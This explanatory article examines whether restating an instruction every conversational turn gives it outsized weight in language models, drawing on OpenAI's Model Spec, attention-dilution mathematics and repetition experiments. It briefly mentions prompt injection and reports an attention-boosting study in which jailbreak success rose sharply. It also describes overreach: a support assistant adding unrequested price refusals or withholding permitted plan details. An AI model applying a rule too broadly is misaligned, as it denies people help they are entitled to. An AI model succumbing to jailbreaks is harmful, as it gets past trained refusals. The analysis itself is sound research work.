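# Does Repeating an Instruction Every Turn Give It Extra Weight with a Language Model?

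## What repeating an instruction changes, and what would count as too much weight

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and customer-service assistants on these models and steer them largely with instructions in ordinary language. Models tend to follow those instructions less reliably as a conversation grows, so many developers restate an important rule at every turn. This takes little effort and often seems to help. It is less clear whether repetition only keeps the rule in force or also gives it more weight than anyone intended, so that it overrides instructions it should not override and affects replies where it is irrelevant.

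### Resending and restating

A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next reply. In a chat application, the context is a list of messages, or turns, each labeled with a role. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, lists five roles: system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) and tool (the output of programs the model has called, such as a web search) (OpenAI, 2025). The application sets each message's role.

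The operator of an application normally puts its standing instructions in one block at the top, the system prompt. In OpenAI's scheme this block is a developer message, but people still commonly call it the system prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers on such instructions, describes them as constraints and preferences that take priority over the user's request and that their writers intend to persist across interactions.

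Suppose a broadband company's support assistant has the rule "never quote prices" in its system prompt, because prices differ by address. A customer writes in about a slow connection and, twenty exchanges later, asks what a faster plan costs.

The model carries nothing over from earlier exchanges. *A Diary It Rereads Every Time* (Bryson, 2026) compares the conversation to a diary that the model is handed at the start of every request and must read through before writing a word. The application usually sends the whole conversation again with each call, including the system prompt. By the twentieth reply, it has sent a system prompt containing "never quote prices" twenty times, but the context for each call contains that instruction only once. If the application also attaches the instruction to every customer message and keeps those additions in the history, the context for the twentieth reply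 contains twenty-one copies.

A developer would be right to say that the model already sees the system prompt every turn, but that doesn't affect how many copies of an instruction the model sees at once.

### Several changes at once

Suppose each customer message is 100 tokens long, each reply is 200, and the rule with its surrounding explanation is 50. If the rule appears only in the system prompt, 5,800 tokens of conversation separate it from the twentieth reply. If the software also restates it after every customer message, the context for that reply contains 21 copies instead of one, the last copy comes immediately before the reply, and the context is 1,000 tokens longer.

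Repeating an instruction often changes its role too. Many applications have no convenient way to insert an operator message mid-conversation, so the developer pastes the rule into the customer's turn as user text. Any improvement could then come from the extra copies, the recency of the last copy, or the change of role, and the added length may have made the improvement smaller.

In practice, these changes don't always happen together. A developer can delete the old restatement each turn and keep only the newest, so that however long the conversation runs, the context holds two copies of the instruction, the original and one right next to the reply. An outsider who hears only "we remind the model every turn" can't tell whether the developer does this or keeps every restatement.

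Restating an instruction can also simply restore it to the context. OpenAI notes in the October 2025 Spec that ChatGPT conversations can outgrow what the model can process, and that the software then cuts the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. An instruction that a user gave once, early on, may then be missing until the user restates it. Comparing this case with one in which the rule never left the context would be misleading.

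### Retention, priority gain and overreach

Most developers who repeat an instruction want retention, meaning that the model keeps following the instruction as the conversation goes on. To use invented numbers, when a customer presses for a price, the assistant might hold to the price rule in 95 of 100 conversations at the first turn but in only 70 by the twentieth. If restating the rule brings the number back to 95, repetition has restored the rule's original weight without adding to it.

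A priority gain is a rise in how often the model follows the rule over a conflicting instruction, measured against that same first-turn level. Suppose the system prompt also contains the rule "explain every charge on the customer's bill", and a customer asks why the March bill went up. An honest explanation has to name amounts, so the two rules conflict, and the company, which wrote both, has never ranked them. If the assistant withholds the amounts in half of such conversations when each rule is stated once, but in nine out of ten when the software restates the price rule every turn, the price rule has gained priority over the other.

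A repeated instruction can be applied too broadly even when it doesn't conflict with another instruction. For example, a customer asks how to restart the router, and the assistant ends its reply by noting that it cannot discuss prices. Or the assistant declines to give the speed of the faster plan, apparently because plan details are closely related to plan prices.

Repetition gives an instruction *outsized* weight when the instruction gets more priority than the authority of its source warrants, or when it overreaches. Authority here means the priority an instruction should have because of who gave it, regardless of its position or number of copies. Retention alone is never too much weight, and a gain in priority only sometimes is. For example, when the company's rule conflicts with a customer's "just give me a rough figure", the rule is supposed to prevail, so a model that follows it 99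 times in 100 instead of 95 is only behaving more as the company is entitled to expect.

### Might the extra weight be a correct reading?

People repeat themselves for a reason. A manager who mentions the price rule at three meetings in a row is telling the staff that it matters more than the rules mentioned once. Wording already works this way with models. Neumann and colleagues cite evidence that "must" in place of "should" can signal a stronger obligation and affect the response, which looks more like competence than a fault. OpenAI also asks for this kind of interpretation in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 revision, which says that models should go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive and understand the intentions behind them. On this view, a model that treated the fifth mention exactly like the first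 would miss part of the message.

The argument works well when a person repeats an instruction, but less well when software does. In the broadband case, a developer decided once to restate "never quote prices", and a loop repeated it every turn. That decision is evidence that the rule matters, so giving it some extra weight over the bill rule is defensible. But the twentieth copy adds no information beyond the second, so if the price rule keeps gaining on the bill rule as copies accumulate, that is hard to justify as a reading of the company's intent. A model can't always tell a loop from an insistent person, although identical wording in identical places is fairly strong evidence of a loop.

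Repeating a request also doesn't give the person making it more authority. A customer who asks for the price ten times has shown how much they want it, but that doesn't change the company's rule about prices. Emphasis mostly affects how strictly a rule holds, not where it applies, so applying a repeated rule too broadly is harder to excuse than giving it more priority. When it is unclear whether a rule applies, such as whether an amount on an old bill counts as a "price", heavy emphasis may be a reason to err on the side of caution, but it is no reason to bring up prices in a reply about a router.

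### What the published rules require

The usual norm for resolving conflicts between instructions is the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. OpenAI calls its more detailed version the chain of command. In the October 2025 text, the model first collects every instruction that might apply and gives each the authority level of the message containing it. The model then discards an instruction if it conflicts with an applicable one from a higher level, if it is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level", or if it looks like a mistake. The number of times an instruction appears is not part of this test. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarizes the order within a level as explicit over implicit, then later over earlier.

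An instruction's position affects its priority, so restating it can cancel a newer instruction by accident. Suppose the system prompt says "never quote prices", and at the eighth turn the company's software inserts a developer message allowing the assistant to quote the price of the basic plan to this one customer. That message is later than the system prompt and of equal rank, so the permission prevails. At the ninth turn the software automatically repeats "never quote prices", also as a developer message. Read literally, the restatement is now the later instruction and cancels the permission, though nobody at the company intended that. A model that goes back to refusing has applied the rule on order, and a single restatement would have been enough. Keeping to the permission could be justified by the company's evident intent, since OpenAI asks models to follow the spirit of instructions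 as well as the letter. Before anyone attributes a gain in priority to the number of copies, they have to subtract the effect of the last copy's position.

Under the same text, a restatement's authority depends on the role of the message that contains it. A copy of the price rule in the customer's turn has only a user's authority, so a later customer message can override that copy but not the original in the system prompt. A copy in a tool output has no authority by default. For the same reason, instructions that an outsider plants in a web page (prompt injection) should fail however often they recur.

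OpenAI's default favours keeping a rule that was stated once. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should "err on the side of assuming that the earlier context is still relevant". In principle, then, "never quote prices" applies at the twentieth turn exactly as it did at the first, and should not need repeating.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and the current text dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports an updated chain of command and a new subsection headed "consider context carefully". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", so the preference for later messages of equal rank has very likely survived.

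The new subsection is the closest thing to a published norm against overreach. The German trade site KIberblick quotes its central sentence about the model in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026): "It should not use or mention context merely because it is available." OpenAI wrote this about memories, files, tool results and earlier conversations, so it applies to a restated rule only by analogy, but the router reply with its note about prices is a fair example of what the sentence forbids. KIberblick also reports that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of the same or a higher level. This limits the argument from emphasis. "The company seems to care a lot about prices" is an inference. It can reasonably help a model choose between two explicit rules that conflict, such as the price rule and the bill rule, but it cannot replace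 an explicit instruction.

Neumann and colleagues name OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as examples of providers that typically set baseline rules developers and users cannot change, so both companies rank some instructions above others. But Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "principles and rules of action" with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Under guidance like Anthropic's, the weight a repeated instruction deserves presumably depends more on what the operator meant by repeating it than on where the last copy appears.

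All of this describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Neumann and colleagues conclude that the technical evidence does not consistently support the assumption that system prompts give stable control.

### An experiment that would settle it

To isolate the effect of repetition, an experimenter would have to independently vary the number of copies, the distance from the last copy to the reply, and the role, while keeping the total length fixed. Comparing "once" with "every turn" cannot do this. The broadband conversation has twenty slots, one after each customer message, and the experimenter can fill each slot with either the price rule or 50 tokens of neutral company text, such as a note on where the head office is. The system prompt always contains the rule once.

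| What fills the slots | Copies at the 20th reply | Tokens from last copy to reply | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5,800 | 0 |
| Rule in all twenty | 21 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Neutral text in all twenty | 1 | 6,800 | 1,000 |
| Neutral text in nineteen, rule in the last | 2 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rule in the first ten, neutral text in the rest | 11 | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| Rule in the tenth only, neutral text in the rest | 2 | 3,500 | 1,000 |

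The informative comparison is between the rule in all twenty slots and the rule in only the last slot. The conversation length and the distance to the last copy are the same in both, but the first has 21 copies of the rule and the second has two. If both produce the same behaviour, the extra copies did nothing and a single well-placed restatement explains the whole benefit. The last two rows repeat the test with the final copy well back in the conversation, in case the number of copies matters only when none of them is close. Running every row with the slots marked as developer, user and tool messages separates the effect of the channel from the other effects.

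Each condition needs several kinds of question at the end. A plain request for a price measures retention, if the experimenter also asked it at the first turn. The question about the March bill measures priority gain against a rule of equal rank, and the router question measures overreach. In a study with only the price request, every increase in caution would count as a success.

All conditions should use the same scripted assistant replies, because earlier replies are part of the context, and nineteen turns in which the assistant declined to name a figure may act as examples for the next one. Since a neutral note about the head office is not an instruction, another control should repeat an unrelated rule of the same length, such as one on British spelling. This would test whether a model grows more cautious after any repeated instruction, regardless of its content.

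## What the theory of attention predicts

Most language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer updates that list with information from earlier tokens in a step called attention. Attention takes a weighted average of this information. The weights add up to one, so each token added to a conversation takes some weight away from the others. A rule stated once might therefore lose influence as the conversation grows.

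### The share an instruction gets

To update a token, the layer first computes a score for each token in view, which measures how well that token matches what the current one needs. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_T$ of the $T$ tokens in the context into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors $v_i$, the information each token passes on:

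$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i v_i$$

Because of the exponential, a token that scores 3 points above another gets $e^3$, or about 20, times its weight.

Suppose an instruction is $m$ tokens long, the context holds $n$ copies of it, and each of its tokens scores $s$ above every other token. Only differences between scores matter, so the other tokens can all score zero. The instruction then contributes $nm \cdot e^s$ to the sum in the denominator, and the remaining $T - nm$ tokens contribute 1 each. The instruction's share of the attention is

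$$A = \frac{nm \, e^s}{nm \, e^s + T - nm}$$

With $s = 3$, one copy of a 20-token instruction gets about 46% of the attention in a 500-token context and about 4% in a 10,000-token context. Twenty copies in the 10,000-token context together get about 46%.

A lead of 3 over everything else is plausible, if a little generous. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's small Gemma models, and the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged between 5.5 and 6 points in both. They also proved that when scores stay within fixed bounds, each token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/T$. How soon that happens depends heavily on $s$. The widest gap they measured was almost 33 points, and with a lead of only 10, a single copy would still hold 98% of the attention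 at 10,000 tokens. To hold half, it needs a lead of 3.2 at 500 tokens and 6.2 at 10,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the context length.

### What steady restating does to the share

Twenty copies at 10,000 tokens give the same figure as one copy at 500 because the instruction makes up 4% of the text in both. Writing $\rho = nm/T$ for that fraction, the formula becomes

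$$A = \frac{\rho \, e^s}{\rho \, e^s + 1 - \rho}$$

and the length of the context drops out. Software that restates a 20-token rule once every 500 tokens holds its share at 46% however long the conversation runs. Restating at a steady rate keeps the share steady and does not make it grow.

The broadband assistant works the same way. For its 50-token price rule, with 300 tokens of conversation per exchange and $s = 3$, the share of attention just before a reply is:

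| Reply | Rule in the system prompt only | Restated every turn, all copies kept | Restated every turn, only the newest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| 5th | 44% | 82% | 61% |
| 10th | 26% | 80% | 42% |
| 20th | 15% | 78% | 26% |

If every copy is kept, the rule's share settles towards 77%. By the twentieth reply, its share is five times what it would be without restating but still lower than at the start, so on this measure repetition only helps the rule keep the share it already had.

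Suppose the system prompt also states the competing bill rule once, in another 50 tokens. If the software restates only the price rule, then by the twentieth reply the price rule has about 76% of the attention and the bill rule about 4%, a ratio of 21 to 1. This ratio equals the number of copies of the price rule, so the price rule's lead over the bill rule grows with every restatement, even though its share of the whole context levels off. If influence follows attention, a repeated rule should gain priority over any rule that the developer does not repeat.

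### What the toy model leaves out

This formula is a simplification. It ignores position, so a copy right next to the reply counts as much as one 5,800 tokens back. This is why the last column of the table looks so poor, and why the formula doesn't capture any effect of recency. It also uses a single set of scores, whereas a real model has many layers, each with many attention heads that have their own scores. Some heads may give an instruction a large enough lead to keep attending to it at any practical length. Tokens after the instruction can also take in information from it and pass that on, so the model may not need to go back to the original text.

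The toy model also leaves out roles. Developers train chat models to treat system messages differently from user messages, which should affect the scores, and a copy pasted into the customer's turn may well score lower than the original. Copies can also differ in content. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the second copy is the first in which every token can draw on a complete earlier statement of the rule. This is a separate reason why repetition might help.

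Dilution also comes from the standard softmax, so models that modify it may avoid the problem. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with context length, so that an important token's share need not shrink. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures at around a million tokens to dilution and tests similar remedies.

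### Attention decay as an explanation of drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed attempt to connect attention with drift, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, though they studied much older models. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". For each round, they then replaced the other chatbot's message with a probe question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates the probability that a text is French. Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages. GPT-3.5 did better but still lost about 10%.

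Li and colleagues suspected attention decay, a shrinking share of attention on the system prompt. They tracked that share in the smaller LLaMA2-7B and found that it did fall. In the head they plotted, it stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, whereas the simple dilution formula predicts a smooth decline with every token, whoever wrote it. They explain the pattern with a simplified transformer, in which the tokens the model generates stay close to directions already present in the system prompt, while a user's tokens bring in new ones. They also found that this share was larger after training with human feedback than before it, which fits the idea that training on roles raises $s$.

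Attention to the system prompt and adherence to it fall together, but the researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. They therefore tested an intervention called split-softmax. If the system prompt's share of attention is $\pi$, the method replaces it with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20% and a share of 46% becomes 68%, so the proportional increase is largest where the share has shrunk most.

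They compared split-softmax with two baselines in LLaMA2-chat-70B. One was repetition, in which the software inserted the system prompt before each user message with some probability. The other was classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. Since any of these methods can damage other abilities, they compared them at equal drops in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Split-softmax did as well as repetition and didn't fill up the context, and it gained more adherence when they allowed a larger drop. Split-softmax was better early in the conversation, and repetition was better late. Guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly after that.

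The toy model predicts the late advantage of repetition, because the number of copies grows with the conversation. But inserting the system prompt more often both adds copies and brings the last one closer to the reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from that of recency. The loss on MMLU is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that heavier repetition made the instruction interfere with an unrelated task, or just that a model answering in French or in character gives fewer answers in the expected form.

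Attention decay is still a hypothesis about why models drift, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes it as one. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Drift No More?*, that drift levels off. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, and found that the gap stayed around a stable level, which dropped when they restated the user's goal at two points. They attribute the stability to forces that pull a model back towards its goal. This conflicts with dilution less than it seems to, because dilution also slows. In the broadband table, the share of a rule stated once falls by 47 points between the first reply and the fifth but by only 12 between the tenth and the twentieth, so a slow decline could look like a plateau in a short experiment.

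### A theorem on forgetting the prompt

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, took the mathematics further. (The title alludes to black holes, which retain almost nothing of the matter that formed them.) Give a model two different prompts, follow both with exactly the same text, and compare the model's internal states $t$ tokens later. Any remaining difference must come from the prompts. Xiang proved that the size of this difference, $\delta(t)$, obeys

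$$\delta(t) \le C \, \frac{P \, (L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $P$ is the length of the longer prompt, $L$ the number of layers and $C$ a constant that depends on the network. The $1/t$ is dilution. The logarithms come from relay, in which later tokens absorb something of the prompt and pass it along; relay slows the fading but can't stop it. Given the text since the prompt, then, the prompt's effect on the next token eventually vanishes.

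The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded, which follows from the design of standard transformers, and that internal activations stay away from zero, which Xiang checked on sample texts but did not prove. It doesn't cover models whose scores scale with context length or whose attention is limited to a sliding window of recent tokens. The constant is so large that, in trained networks, the bound becomes useful only at lengths far beyond those Xiang measured, so a developer can't use it to predict what happens at the twentieth turn.

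Measurements fill part of that gap. In small trained models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, the difference in the deeper layers shrank roughly as $t^{-0.6}$, so each doubling of the text's length removed about a third of the remaining difference.

The condition "given the text since the prompt" matters a great deal for instructions. When Xiang let the models write freely, the prompt's language could still be identified from the output after 512 tokens with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but details of the prompt's content could not. French text leads to more French text, however much attention the original instruction gets. A rule like "never quote prices" isn't reinforced this way, because nineteen replies about a slow connection look the same with or without it. Rules that don't change ordinary replies should therefore need restating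 most.

The theorem covers a prompt given once. A restatement restarts the count of $t$, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the effects of many restatements accumulate.

### Raising attention without adding copies

Adding a fixed bonus $B$ to the score of every instruction token multiplies each token's weight by $e^B$. In the formula for $A$, this has the same effect as multiplying the number of copies by $e^B$ while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. A bonus of 3 on one copy has about the same effect as twenty copies. Experiments that boost attention directly therefore show the effect of a larger attention share alone, without the longer context and the more recent last copy that come with real repetition.

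Xiang gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct the system prompt "answer only in French" and had it generate 2,048 tokens. A moderate boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. Boosting raised the 1.5-billion-parameter version's share from 84% to between 94% and 100%. Xiang then ran eight-turn conversations with the larger model, in which an English-speaking user kept asking for the next chapter of a story. The best boost raised the share of conversations that stayed in French throughout from 78% to 91%. With only 32 conversations per condition, that is a gain of four conversations, which Xiang calls a trend.

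The boost also made the model talk about the instruction more often. In the single-turn test on the larger model, the share of outputs that did this in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. This is overreach, like the note about prices in the router reply. These figures probably overstate the problem, because Xiang forced the model to keep writing to a fixed length and much of the extra text was filler after the story had ended. In the eight-turn conversations, the excess was mostly in the first reply, and talk about the instruction was at its normal level in the late turns. The excess was worse with a constant boost than with one that started small and grew with the length of the text.

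Dilution has hardly begun at the first reply, so a boost then raises the instruction above its normal share of attention, while in later turns it mostly restores what has been lost. If repetition works the same way, the model is most likely to over-apply the instruction when copies make up a large part of the text, as when an application attaches a long rule to every one-line message. A twentieth copy in a long conversation would be less of a concern.

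Other boosting experiments show the same trade-off. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) models instruction following as a competition between rules from the instruction and rules from the rest of the context, and derives a share of the same form as $A$. The theory predicts that a boost makes an instruction harder to override, but that too large a boost suppresses details needed for the task. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tuned boost raised success at expressing a requested emotion from 69% to 88%. Success on jailbreak tasks, which try to get past the model's trained refusals, rose from 0% to 59%, which looks like a clear gain in priority.

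SpotLight, a method from Venkateswaran and Contractor's *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), is designed to guarantee an instruction a minimum share of attention. When the minimum was 20%, a model instructed to sound sad still answered the question "How do you define art?" When it was 40%, the model wrote only about being sad and didn't answer.

In one test, Guardieiro and colleagues used actual copies. They gave a small transformer trained on logic puzzles repeated text designed to make it drop a fact or suppress a rule. The more they boosted the original rules, the more times they had to repeat the disruptive text for it to work. This trade-off largely matches the formula, though the network was far simpler than a chatbot.

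### Is attention the same as influence?

All these predictions assume that an instruction that receives more attention has more effect on the reply, but there are good reasons to doubt this. The output of attention is the sum of $\alpha_i v_i$, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. Such tokens, called attention sinks, are common in trained models. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, defines them as tokens that receive heavy attention but carry little information. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in several models that process both images and text, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output's size.

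Conversely, *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not change a layer's output. If the layer filters out the irrelevant tokens' value vectors, the instruction's contribution shrinks but keeps its direction, and the normalisation that follows restores its size. Even Xiang, whose theory rests on dilution, found that the raw attention on a prompt was a poor guide to how much of the prompt survived in a fully trained model.

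In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested instructions directly by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and telling it not to use that word. Where the model's tendency to say the forbidden word was strongest, it gave about the same attention to the instruction whether it obeyed or failed, with the words "Do not" receiving 0.6% in both cases. The two cases differed only in the last six of the 28 layers, where other parts of the network favoured the forbidden word more strongly in the failures.

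At least one study has found a link between attention and overreach. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and added constraints that its own correct answer already met. Many models then failed some of the same problems, and on mathematics tasks, attention to the constraints was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. The extra attention may have caused the failures, but it is just as possible that models attend more to the constraints once their solutions have gone wrong.

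The boosting experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers changed the attention and the behaviour followed. Attention share is thus a poor measure of influence, but changing it can change behaviour. The formula predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. Rana's result comes from short prompts, in which dilution has barely started, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from restating a rule that a long conversation has diluted. It is evidence against expecting extra copies to improve compliance much when an instruction already has its normal share of attention.

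## Experiments within a single prompt

The simplest experiments on repetition use one prompt and one reply, with no other instruction competing with the repeated text. These prompts are usually short, so attention to the first copy has hardly been diluted. If a second copy still helps, it must do so by some means other than restoring lost attention.

### The whole prompt, twice

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models the entire prompt twice in a single input. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions and on two list tasks of their own. They asked the models not to reason before answering. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none. They used a loose threshold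 for significance (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

The researchers designed the list tasks to show the benefits of repeating the prompt at their best. In one task, the model reads 50 names and then the question "What's the 25th name?" Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% of the time with two.

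Since each token can draw only on the tokens before it, the model processes all 50 names in the first copy before it reaches the question, with little to indicate that their positions will matter. In the second copy, every name comes after a complete statement of the question. The multiple-choice results fit this account. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it, where the model could already use the question to interpret them.

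To check that the gain didn't come from length alone, Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with periods to the same length, which brought no improvement. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that padding can help models that read images as well as text. Inserting a blank white image between two copies of the question raised reasoning scores by 1.6 points in one model and 0.9 in another, compared with the two copies alone, but did almost nothing in a third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra positions give a model somewhere to store intermediate results. This effect is too small to explain the jump on the list task, but it is comparable to some of the smaller gains that researchers have attributed to repetition.

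Under the attention formula, doubling the whole prompt gives no part of it extra weight. *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on models that make predictions from tables, includes a proof that if every token has the same number of identical copies, the common factor cancels and the output doesn't change. In the broadband example, pasting the whole prompt twice doubles both the price rule and the bill rule, so neither gains weight relative to the other. The proof assumes identical copies, so it doesn't cover the list task, where repetition helps because the second copy can draw on the first.

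### Models that reason first

Most of the benefit disappears when a model can write out its reasoning. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step thinking, repetition won 5 of 28 tests, lost one and made no significant difference in 22, which is not far from chance. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model, where repeating the question added 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly but only 0.7 when it could reason first. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt, so the model already repeats those parts itself.

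Copying more of the prompt into the reasoning doesn't seem to help further. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning overlapped word for word with a long mathematical prompt. Accuracy was 55–64% when the overlap was below 40%, but fell to 11% and eventually zero as the overlap rose above that. The pattern held among problems that needed the same number of steps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. However, a model may copy more because it is already failing, so the copying may not cause the drop in accuracy.

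Images are an exception. When an image comes before the question, the model processes the image without the question, and nothing it writes later can change that. Repeating the image and question together added 1.3 points to Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score with direct answers and 1.4 when reasoning was allowed. Zhang and colleagues also found gains of 1.1 to 1.7 points in GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and of 2.2 to 2.9 points in Qwen3.8-27B at three levels of reasoning effort. Repetition therefore still helps when reasoning can't replace a second reading of the input. Instructions are normally text, so the text-only result is a better guide to them, and a model that reasons before it replies probably benefits less from a second copy.

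### Only the question

Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question. They tested five models on three question-answering datasets, giving the question once, three times or five times, and found no significant difference for any model or dataset. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 58%, 58% and 59% on HotPotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts.

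Part of the reason is that their standard prompt put the passage before the question. The model could already use the whole passage when processing the question, so further copies added little. But they also tried placing the question both before and after the passage, which let the model process the passage in light of the question, and this didn't help either. The difference in results more likely comes from the tasks. To find a fact in a passage, a model has to match the question against text it has already processed. On one dataset, most of the models scored 94–99% with a single copy. Finding the 25th name requires information about position that the model may not have recorded on the first pass.

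They also tested questions without a passage, which comes closest to repeating a whole prompt. Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, improved on all three datasets, including from 24% to 30% on HotPotQA, while the two largest models' scores barely changed. A test with 500 questions per dataset could easily miss a real gain of two or three points, but it does rule out an effect as large as the one on the list task.

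### Only the instruction

A developer who restates a rule normally repeats only that rule, not the whole prompt or the customer's question. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) reports the closest single-prompt test of that practice. Lavrenko instructed seven models to work through a medical multiple-choice question under eight headings in a fixed order, and not to choose an answer before the third heading. He placed the instruction in the system prompt, before the question, after the question, or in any combination of these, and used a program to check whether all eight parts met the requirements. Each row below covers 300 questions and all seven models.

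| Where the instruction stood | Copies | Passed all eight checks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1 | 88.8% | 60.4% |
| Before the question | 1 | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| After the question | 1 | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| System prompt and before | 2 | 91.5% | 60.3% |
| System prompt and after | 2 | 94.5% | 60.6% |
| Before and after | 2 | 93.5% | 59.7% |
| All three places | 3 | 93.2% | 60.1% |

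A second copy raised the average pass rate from 90.2% to 93.2%, removing 30% of the failures, and a third added less than 0.1 percentage points. The attention formula also predicts diminishing returns. A 50-token instruction in a 500-token prompt, with a lead of 3, gets 69% of the attention with one copy, 82% with two and 87% with three. But pass rates this close to 100% would level off anyway, so the match isn't strong evidence for the formula.

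The averages hide how much the results varied with where the copies were placed. A single copy just before the question did better than copies both there and in the system prompt. Moving a single copy from the system prompt to just before the question gained 3.8 points, more than the average gain from adding a second copy, even though the two places are next to each other and differ mainly in role. The number of copies therefore predicts performance poorly here. Recency doesn't explain the results either, because a single copy at the very end did about as badly as a single copy in the system prompt. The best arrangement had one copy in the system prompt and one after the question. Perhaps the first copy lets the model read the question with the procedure already available, and the second lets it read the procedure in light of the question, but Lavrenko didn't test the mechanism.

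Many of the improvements were hard to see. Lavrenko compared 30 pairs of replies in which the extra copy had turned a fail into a pass, without knowing which reply came from which prompt. The two replies looked equally compliant in 20 pairs, and the reply to the duplicated instruction looked better in the other ten.

The instruction also forbids settling on an answer too early, but the share of replies that did so rose from 1.5% with one copy to 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three. If extra copies simply gave an instruction more weight, the models should have followed this part more often too. More plausibly, repetition helped them produce the visible parts of the procedure, such as naming an alternative diagnosis, but did not help them avoid settling too early.

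Lavrenko also added a trailing copy to a system in which a separate program edits the model's reasoning as it appears. In cases of sudden sensorineural hearing loss, the share of replies that mentioned steroids, the treatment the test looked for, rose from 84.2% to 97.1%. In cases of conductive hearing loss, the share that kept to the right diagnosis fell from 78.6% to 73.8%. A developer who tested only the first condition would have missed the drop. The editing rules were written for that first condition, so the drop may come from the way the copy and the editor interact.

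### Emphasis and a reminder

Psychologists call it a failure of prospective memory when someone forgets to do something they had planned, such as posting a letter on the way home. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B for similar lapses. Mittal added a second task, such as a trivia question or some arithmetic, to prompts that asked for a piece of writing with a formatting rule, such as an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal reports that this reduced compliance with the rule by 2–21%. When the second task was five arithmetic problems, o4-mini's compliance fell from 86% to 67%.

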